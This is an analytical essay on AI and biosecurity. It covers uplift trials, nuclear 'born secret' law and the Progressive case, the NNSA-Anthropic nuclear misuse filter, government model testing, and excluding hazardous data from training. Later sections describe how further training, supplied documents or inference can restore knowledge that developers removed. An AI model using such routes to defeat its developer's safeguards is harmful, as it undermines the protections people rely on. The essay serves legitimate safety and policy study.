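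A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain every failure. In the DNA task, people went wrong partly because the models gave them wrong information about sequences and materials. This is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and check, and developers have good prospects of improving it. Hong and colleagues mention that newer models trained specifically for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. If wrong answers held people back in the summer of 2025, a better model might have raised the success rate without any improvement in people's manual skill.

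Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", but their participants only answered questions and wrote code. The results are strong evidence about expertise, but they provide little evidence about tacit skill and do not show that it has stopped mattering. Zhang and colleagues call the effect in laboratories an urgent open question.

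The two sides would disagree less if they separated two meanings of "tacit knowledge". Some practical knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. A model can supply a good deal of this when a user describes a problem, and on this point Brent and McKelvey have the stronger argument. Other skills come only from practice, and a model can at most tell the user what to practise. In the eight-week trial, many novices learned to grow cells, but we can't tell from it how many would have finished the harder tasks in a year. Laboratory automation could reduce the need for manual skill, which is one reason to watch tests like OpenAI's simulated project.

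### The trials nobody has run

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues used models from the summer of 2025. Two newer models became available in the last weeks, too late to make much difference. Companies had released better models by the time the researchers published in February 2026, and by December the original ones were well over a year old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. It remains the best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory, but it can't show that the models of late 2026 are safe.

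There also seems to be no published laboratory trial that compares experts with and without a model. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that one of its models had improved an existing laboratory method, but it did not test how much the model helped the people using it. The lack of a trial with experts is the more serious gap, because some experts might need only a little help to do something dangerous. They already have most of the manual skill that novices lack, they are better at catching a model's errors, and models have helped them considerably in written tasks.

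Such a trial would be expensive, and its results could be hard to publish. If experts with a model did far better, a detailed account of where it helped would be what Bostrom calls an information hazard. Zhang and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they published evidence that novices can outscore experts. They reported totals and averages, left out operational details, and argued that hiding the result would have made it harder to develop safeguards.

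## How nuclear secrecy treats reconstructed knowledge, and what biology lacks

Suppose an evaluator with a security clearance found that a model trained only on public text had reproduced the main findings of a secret report. If the report was about biological weapons, Executive Order 13526 would not cover the model's answer, because the government neither owned nor controlled it. A different law would apply to a report about nuclear weapons, and the answer might be secret as soon as the model produced it.

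### Restricted Data

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. The Act puts nuclear information in a legal category of its own, Restricted Data. This covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information or who paid for the work, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*

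Anyone who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to give a foreign country an advantage. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to commit this crime.

The secrecy is less automatic than the nickname suggests. Under the Energy Department's current rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is secret until the department's director of classification decides whether to classify it. The director considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a foreign state or terrorists, and whether the public would benefit from publication. If there is significant doubt, the director must leave the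 information unclassified. When a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal details.

Restricted Data isn't automatically declassified after 25 years, as other secrets may be. A leak doesn't declassify it either, although officials will consider declassification if the leak is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data who see what looks like a nuclear secret in a newspaper must not confirm that it is secret or comment on its accuracy. According to the rules, such a comment can do greater damage by confirming the secret.

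### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce this law against The Progressive, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and put together an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. In late February the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

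James Goodale, who had been the New York Times' lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) why the government's theory was unusual. The government had to show only that the article met the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind described in the Act. It did not have to prove that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

On 26 March Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the court had decided the case. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) started from the strong presumption in American law against prior restraint, or orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1931 the Supreme Court had allowed a narrow exception, with wartime troop movements as its example, and Warren thought the technical details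 of a hydrogen bomb belonged in the same exception. The Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but he distinguished that case because those documents were historical, the government had shown little likely harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute had specifically prohibited their release.

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren found that some of the article's central concepts were not. He added that even if some of the information was public, the court had to recognise "the human skills and expertise" that went into the article, since Morland had to pick out the relevant facts and make correct guesses. This is the argument from judgement that Quist accepted, applied to a private citizen. Warren conceded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry and skilled scientists,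 but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

The deciding factor for the judge was the "disparity of risk," as he called it. Someone could later correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

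The argument from disparity has no obvious limit. Almost any restriction on speech looks small beside the end of civilisation, so a judge who compares only the worst outcomes will almost always favour suppression. Warren found that publication could materially shorten the time some countries needed to develop a hydrogen bomb, but he did not estimate how likely any of them was to use the article or how much time it would save.

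Warren himself was uneasy about the ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle and warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, then a new method of combining genetic material. Warren offered the two sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. They did not take up the offer, and he issued the injunction that day.

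The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on open library shelves at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, for several years. Newspapers had also begun to print their own accounts of the bomb. In June, in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren refused. He held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He dismissed the newspaper accounts as vague and speculative, relying on an earlier decision that distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by an official in a position to know.

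But by then the government had itself officially confirmed a good deal. It had told the editors which parts of the article were secret and agreed in writing that one of the misfiled reports contained what it called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Suing to suppress an article makes it hard to follow the rule against commenting.

The government dropped its case after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The injunction had delayed it by about seven months. Warren's decision doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private person's deductions as its own secrets, or on how much of a secret must be public before an injunction becomes pointless.

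### When a model's answer matches a secret

Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, argue that the Act could apply to AI. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model worked only from public sources, as Morland did. They think there is a high chance a court would find a violation.

That seems too confident, because the Act also requires a reason to believe that the data will do harm. In Zhang and Henderson's reading of the 1979 ruling, Warren more or less assumed such a reason existed once the government had shown the information to be dangerous. A developer would be in a weak position by that standard, particularly if it had publicly warned that its models might soon pose nuclear risks. But Energy Department officials had told The Progressive's editors that the article contained secrets and that publishing it would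 break the law. A company whose model gives millions of answers a day has usually had no such warning about any of them. It also can't easily find out whether an answer contains secrets, because people who know the secrets aren't allowed to confirm them.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model's parameters, the model itself, or at least those parameters, might be "born secret". If a company instead keeps the model on its own computers and filters its answers, perhaps only the answers would be. The Energy Department's rules give some support to classifying the parameters. They define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which would seem to include a file of parameters. But developers can't reliably identify which parameters hold a particular fact, and no court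 can get the model back once people have downloaded it.

AI also weakens the factual basis for an injunction like Warren's. His reasoning relied on the skill Morland had needed, and the government told him in June that nobody else had published anything as accurate. If many people could get a similar account from a model in an afternoon, neither point would hold. The information might still meet the definition of Restricted Data, but an order against one publisher would no longer do much to protect it. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should then put more effort into "downstream interventions" than into restricting information. For nuclear weapons, that would include guarding uranium and plutonium, a safeguard that has no close equivalent for most pathogens.

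### Would a biological version work?

Congress could pass a similar law for biology, perhaps covering "all data concerning the design, manufacture or utilization of biological weapons", whoever produced it. The government would no longer have to own information to classify it, so officials could classify a model's answer or a private laboratory's result if it matched the old production files.

In biology, the definition would cover far too much. Nuclear officials can separate weapons physics from the rest of physics fairly well. Under their rules, for example, they presume that data on materials is secret if it describes conditions reached in nuclear explosions and is "principally useful only" for weapons. Very little biology meets that description. Data on how a pathogen grows, survives or resists a drug is useful for a weapon mainly for the same reasons it is useful for a vaccine or a diagnosis.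 The Code of Federal Regulations lists biology and medicine, along with mathematics and chemistry, among the basic sciences that nuclear officials should presume to be unclassified. A biological secrecy law would have to reverse this presumption for at least part of biology.

Much of the harm from a "born secret" law in biology would fall on doctors and public health agencies. Warren could say that citizens did not need technical details to debate the hydrogen bomb, and hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories needed them for their work. Many people in biology do need such details for their work, as the disputes over the botulinum and H5N1 papers showed. Under such a law, a hospital scientist who made an alarming discovery might hesitate to tell a colleague abroad before hearing back from a government office.

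A law of this kind would also face a harder challenge under the First Amendment than the nuclear one did. The government would defend it with a single preliminary ruling from 1979 that no higher court reviewed. Warren's finding that harm was direct and immediate depended on the extreme destructiveness of a weapon that only five countries possessed. For most biological papers, the government would have to argue that an unknown person might one day combine the result with materials and skills that the paper doesn't supply. It would have a much stronger case against a method for causing a pandemic, because the disparity of risk would be as large as it was in Warren's case, and a judge might accept his reasoning.

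In such a case the government might not need a new statute. Warren thought the direct and irreparable harm he foresaw would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. No appeals court has reviewed that part of his ruling, but officials could still cite it if they learned that someone was about to publish a dangerous biological method. They could do much less about a model that had already given the method to a user in private.

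A narrower law would be easier to defend. After the war, Camp Detrick's reviewers released much of their biology but held back reports on production and munitions, so officials have drawn a workable line before. Congress could restrict only methods of making and delivering a weapon that have no realistic peaceful use, and could require a senior official to decide each case in writing, as the Secretary of Energy does. But vaccine makers also grow microbes on a large scale, and a law written to spare them would cover less of the help an AI model can give. In the uplift trials, models helped people find sources, correct mistakes and understand ordinary laboratory work, which no one could sensibly make secret.

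Researchers and AI developers would also need to know what the law prohibited, but a detailed guide to forbidden biology would serve as an official list of promising ideas for weapons. The Energy Department keeps much of its own guidance within the government for this reason. That is tolerable because most nuclear weapons scientists work for the government or its contractors, but most biologists don't.

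### The nuclear misuse filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has found a way to share some of its judgement without such a list becoming public. In April 2024 it began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In 2025, after a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic built a misuse filter together.

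They had to do it without sharing what each most wanted to protect. The agency couldn't reveal nuclear secrets, and the company didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they proceeded:

1. Government experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure setting, and learned what worrying conversations look like.
2. They wrote a list of risk indicators, which help to tell a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of classification that allowed the company to receive it.
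3. Anthropic turned the indicators into a filter.
4. Starting from examples supplied by the agency, the company generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the filter on them.
5. The agency checked whether the filter had sorted them correctly, and the company revised it. They repeated the cycle several times.

The officials judged which questions should cause concern, and did not have to tell the company whether any answer was technically right. Disclosing those concerns is much safer than confirming answers, but anyone who stole the indicators would still learn what worries the agency, so the company has to guard them.

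In the preliminary test, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. These figures are good, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they appear. Because all the errors were missed warnings, the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying and only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have a fair chance of raising no false alarms in 80 of them.

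That matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare. If ten out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were worrying, and the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and find nine or ten real cases. Anthropic saw false alarms once it began running the filter on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

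Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called the project security theatre. According to the institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect. The Progressive case partly rebuts this, because Morland had no secret documents and still worked out enough to alarm the government. Khlaaf's argument is stronger if she means that nobody has publicly shown that Claude can do what Morland did. The results of the NNSA's tests are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much danger the filter averts.

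### Government testing in biology

Biology has no close equivalent of the NNSA. One department holds America's nuclear secrets and has the legal authority to decide how much to release. The government's knowledge of biological weapons is spread across several departments, including defence, health and homeland security, and most of the relevant science isn't secret. AI companies have built their own biological filters, largely without a government list of this kind.

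In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for biological risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). NIST (2026) adds that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions avoids the difficulty in RAND's 2024 trial, where nobody could tell whether a model lacked information or would refuse to give it.

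Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and in November 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of a Claude model that included biology. Neither can compel a company to take part. Cleared testers could compare a model's answers with old weapons files, which no university or company can do. But, as under the nuclear rule against commenting, they couldn't tell the developer which answers matched without confirming the secret. They could safely report a general level of risk, or pass on indicators as the NNSA did, but the developer would have to take much of the rest on trust.

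Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that companies and governments currently each lack information the other has. Companies don't have classified intelligence about what states and terrorist groups are trying to do, and governments don't have the companies' knowledge of their models or their records of suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships staffed by people cleared to see both kinds of information.

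They think this ignorance has distorted the testing. Companies concentrate on a lone terrorist making a pandemic virus, and pay much less attention to states, organised groups, chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread between people. These threats involve different technical steps, so testing a model on viruses reveals little about whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. Someone who asks a model about chemical attacks today may also be practising for a biological one. In October, Scale AI began to fill part of this gap by releasing DualChem, a benchmark of chemical risks made in partnership with the American testing centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

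The complaint about missing information is persuasive for user records, which governments don't have, but less so for intelligence. A company that based its safeguards on secret reports as poor as those on Iraq before the 2003 invasion might be worse off than one that relied on published history. Old production records are probably more reliable, but they describe past programmes rather than anyone's current plans. Sharing user records with security agencies would also worry many innocent users, including the biologists whose questions look most suspicious. Hersman (2026) has since argued, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, for an AI threat fusion centre modelled on the offices where agencies pool intelligence about terrorism.

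AI models already run on classified networks, though little about this is public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Tech Policy Press that, as he understood it, the US government uses Anthropic's models on Amazon's hardware, including a cloud service for top secret work. Giving a model secret files to analyse doesn't change its parameters, but training it on them would, and officials would then have to protect the model as they protect the files. An analyst could use a model with or without this training to check what the open literature reveals about an old weapons programme. No agency has said that it has done this for biology.

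### A secret that companies chose to keep

The question of who decides came up in cryptography in December 2026. On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

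Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify its own analysis of the weaknesses. It has no clear power to classify the companies' research unless it commissioned the work or has since taken control of it, and neither company has suggested that it did either. So the companies restricted the findings themselves, after what they call close consultation with officials on "what to disclose and when". The arrangement is closer to Rosebury's promise in 1942 than to the Atomic Energy Act. But officials may have had more influence than the law gave them. Earlier in the year the White House had asked Anthropic to hold back a model, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific authority to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have harmed its relationship with the government.

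The companies had a good reason to keep quiet, because anyone who learned the methods could attack systems that still use the old cryptography, and defenders need time to replace it. Both companies plan to finish replacing their own by mid-2027. But the secrecy has none of the checks that Congress and presidents have placed on government secrets. The findings have no date by which they must become public, no panel hears appeals, and nobody can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies, along with officials, also had some say in who would be told more than the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details.

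Prince also told readers to assume that the problem affected two widely used families of encryption. A capable mathematician with a strong model now knows from that hint and the official warnings that there is something to find and roughly where to look, much as virologists did after the H5N1 results. Since two companies made their discoveries independently, a third could probably do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge in the statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

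They can accept that risk because a replacement exists. The newer encryption standards use different mathematics, so the secret will no longer matter much once everyone has switched. A company whose model found a way to make a disease resist treatment would have no replacement ready. It would have to keep the method from attackers until someone developed a new treatment, which could take years. The scientists developing that treatment would need to know at least part of the method.

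## Leaving hazardous biology out of AI training

Companies can also keep dangerous knowledge out of their models through training-data exclusion, which means removing hazardous material from the data before training. Developers need no legal power over the material to do this, because nothing obliges them to use everything in print and anyone can still read the published papers.

### From a definition to a trained model

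Developers follow much the same steps for text as for genetic data:

1. They decide what counts as hazardous. For genetic data the rule can be simple, such as leaving out every virus that infects people. Text takes more judgement, because a paper on vaccine production may share much of its content with a report on weapons.
2. They look for it. A language model's training text runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the reading. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cleared about 92 percent of documents with a quick search for telltale terms. A small language model, which had learned from labelled examples to recognise hazardous biology, could then check the rest.
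3. They remove it, and usually add harmless documents to keep the amount of data the same.
4. They train a new model from scratch. For a proper test, they also train a twin on the complete data.
5. They compare the two models, both on the abilities they wanted to remove and on those they wanted to keep.

Training takes far more computing than any other step. O'Brien and colleagues' search of the training data for hazardous biology used less than 1 percent as much. Developers train a new model from scratch because nobody has a reliable way to delete knowledge from a finished one. Existing methods tend to suppress the knowledge, and a little further training often brings it back.

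Researchers don't want to write and publish real weapons questions, so they test models on harmless questions about related biology. A low score is good evidence that a model knows less about the subject, but weaker evidence that it couldn't help someone cause harm.

### Biological models trained without viruses

ESM3 is a family of AI models that predict and design proteins. Before releasing a small open-weight version, ESM3-open, the developers removed from its training data 10.6 million sequences from viruses and from other organisms and toxins that the US government regulates as dangerous. They also deleted about 14 percent of the keywords that let users describe the protein they want.

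The developers also trained a model of the same size on all the data, and they report the comparison in the supplement to the 2025 ESM3 paper. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. A score of 1 means that a model ranked the mutations exactly as laboratory measurements did, and 0 means that the two rankings were unrelated. Leaving out the data lowered the score on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a simple method that uses no information about the protein's relatives. Predictions of the shapes of viral proteins worsened less, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a different scale. On other proteins, the score for predicting the effects of mutations barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45.

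*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) describes an AI model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The larger version has 40 billion parameters. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model's predictions for proteins from human viruses then bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. But the developers didn't train an otherwise identical model on data that included those viruses, so it is unclear how much ability the exclusion removed.

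Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained an older protein model, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without various groups of viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins reduced performance on viral tasks more in the larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved 99 percent as much as those trained with them at predicting mutations in nonviral proteins, but only about 36 percent as much at predicting mutations in viral ones.

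They also tested how much data a developer has to remove. In models with 650 million parameters, excluding only the viruses that infect humans removed 0.11 percent of the data. Excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8 percent, over 40 times as much, but reduced the model's performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. A narrow exclusion may therefore achieve much of the effect while sparing most research on other viruses, although the advantage of a broad exclusion grew with model size.

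The losses behind these averages varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that their largest model had become worse at predicting mutations. A model can therefore score much worse on viruses on average but lose little on a particular virus that worries officials.

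### Language models trained without hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters. For the strictest version, they skipped the second check and removed every document that the term search had caught. This removed 8.4 percent of the main training text and 9.4 percent of the more specialised text they added at the end.

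The standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology was easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, and those trained without hazardous text did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, excluding hazardous text lowered scores less than a rival method that disrupts a finished model's handling of the subject. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

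Exclusion also lasted longer than other safeguards. The models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related biology, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Further training on unrelated text, which companies often use to adapt a model, quickly undid the rival method but did not bring back the excluded knowledge. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false accounts of the hazardous topics, with no clear benefit. The false text often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the vocabulary.

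Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a smaller effect the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third. Performance on general knowledge, prose and programming did not fall significantly. When the team removed text more aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized and did not publish the share of text it had removed, so it is hard to say why the two studies differ.

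Hazardous text is difficult to find in training data, as one of Chen and colleagues' failures shows. A large model was the best of their tools at spotting such text in artificial examples. But when they added this model as a second check on real training data, the finished model contained slightly more knowledge about weapons than if they had excluded nothing.

Later work suggests that exclusion becomes more effective as language models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model knew about as much medicine as one trained on the complete text with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was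 about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored about as well as someone guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. It also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than a model trained on everything, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to know a dangerous subject to recognise requests about it.

Excluding text from training may work better for hazardous biology than for other unwanted content. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as abusive language, which need no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that exclusion seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

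### How excluded knowledge can return

A user can supply a document that the developer left out of training. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given the passage containing the answer. This is a serious gap, since most current models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little here, because a person who can find the document can also read it. In Zhang and colleagues' long virology task, models gave no measurable help once everyone had the key paper, which supports this argument. But a model that can read the right paper may also be able to correct a novice's mistakes.

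Further training can also restore what a developer excluded. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their models on the missing viral proteins, the models regained almost all of their lost performance, at a cost nearly anyone could afford. Evo 2's developers had warned that later training might get round their exclusion of viruses. Other researchers then trained the model on some of the excluded viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that escape immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from that experiment that exclusion alone is not enough.

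O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone who can do a little further training can do more at small extra cost. They argue that the main obstacle would be getting good data. The harmless test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and a collection on actual weapons would take rarer expertise. This is a reasonable defence of excluding hazardous text, because the knowledge is scattered and someone has to judge which sources are sound. It will be less convincing if AI models get better at judging sources. It fails for most viral proteins, because their sequences are already in public databases.

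A capable model might also infer information left out of its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents. In biology the evidence is mixed. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports that refining several protein models using only human proteins improved predictions for viral proteins more than for other non-human ones. The gain also appeared in a model built on ESM3, whose developers had excluded viral sequences from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that training on permitted, non-viral measurements restored part of what their models had lost. But when they left out particular viral families, performance suffered mostly on those families, and the models did not readily compensate by learning from others.

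Researchers have hardly tested the question for language models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small by current standards and weren't trained to follow instructions or work through long problems. The leading models of late 2026 can work through long problems well enough for OpenAI to test them on predicting the results of unpublished experiments. Such a model, if it knew general biology well, might work out much of what its developer had removed from the training data, but no published study has tested this.

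### The cost to vaccines and surveillance

The viruses that developers most want to exclude are also the ones that public health agencies most need to understand. The vaccine maker BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep further trained an earlier ESM model on proteins from the COVID virus. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, the model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other researchers use viral data to forecast how seasonal influenza, dengue and RSV (a common lung infection) will change. Their model, described in *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees*, published in November 2026, matched or beat the alternatives, though it only modestly outperformed a simpler statistical method.

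A model trained on viruses can be clearly better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. LucaVirus, presented in June 2026 in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, predicted the effects of mutations in the COVID virus better than Evo 2 did. The two models differ in other ways, so excluding such viruses from Evo 2's training data may not explain the whole gap.

BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted their model with further training, the same method that can undo an exclusion. A health agency that needs a model to understand an excluded virus can add the data itself. The easier this is, the less the exclusion hinders science, but the easier it also is for everyone else to add the data. A safeguard that resisted further training would hinder vaccine researchers too, unless the developer gave them a different model.

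Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from a single training run. During training, they direct most of what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a small part that they can later switch off. Without that part, the model performs much as if it had never seen the subject. They did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in one run, at a fifth of the cost of training five separate models. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only a little further training afterwards, and expect that more further training would recover some of the missing knowledge.

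With this method, a company could publish the version without virology and offer the complete one to vetted users, but it would have to guard the detachable part closely. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for models that stay on a company's own computers. The company could train the model without hazardous text and connect it to a library of that text only for trusted users. The model's ability to use documents it wasn't trained on would then be an advantage.

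### How exclusion differs from classification

Classification and exclusion from training both depend on someone deciding in advance what knowledge is too dangerous to share. Classifying a report keeps it from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, whereas any virologist can still read a paper that a developer leaves out of training, and any other company can train on it. Exclusion is therefore a weaker measure, but it does much less harm to science. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, as cautious officials do, but nobody lost access to a document as a result.

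Exclusion also covers material that Executive Order 13526 doesn't, such as privately funded journal articles. If developers do it voluntarily, it raises none of the constitutional problems of a "born secret" law for biology. Classification protects unpublished findings, and exclusion can complement it by keeping published ones out of training data.

They also create some of the same problems. A developer that finds the hazardous documents among hundreds of millions of others has made a compilation of them. It lacks the expert judgement of Rosebury's review, but it would still save an adversary much searching. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but refused to release the documents they had removed. Harmless items can also be dangerous in combination, and software that assesses each item separately would miss this. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman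 and Cummings, 2026) argues that large collections of genomic data may contribute to advanced abilities even if the data come from unregulated organisms.

Developers face far fewer rules than officials do. They can exclude any text from training, for as long as they like, without telling anyone. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned removing hazardous text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

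Developers can also decide to exclude nothing. The makers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, knew of the exclusions in ESM3-open and Evo 2's predecessor but still trained on viruses. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses infect humans. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new language model's training text and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

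### Why open-weight models depend on it

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, add misuse filters and close suspicious accounts. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement, suppressing knowledge this way is plausible only when people use the model through a service the developer monitors. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those protections, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. The best time for the developer to limit what such a model knows is before training.

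This affects biological AI models most, because their developers usually publish the parameters. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 percent of the biological AI tools the surveyors judged potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Refusal training also works less well on these models than on language models.

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 say they released their models anyway so that other scientists could check them, build on them and study their risks. Before releasing ESM3-open, its developers gave the model and a report on its risks to outside experts, who agreed unanimously that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Both teams treated excluding hazardous data as a precaution and did not claim that it made misuse impossible.

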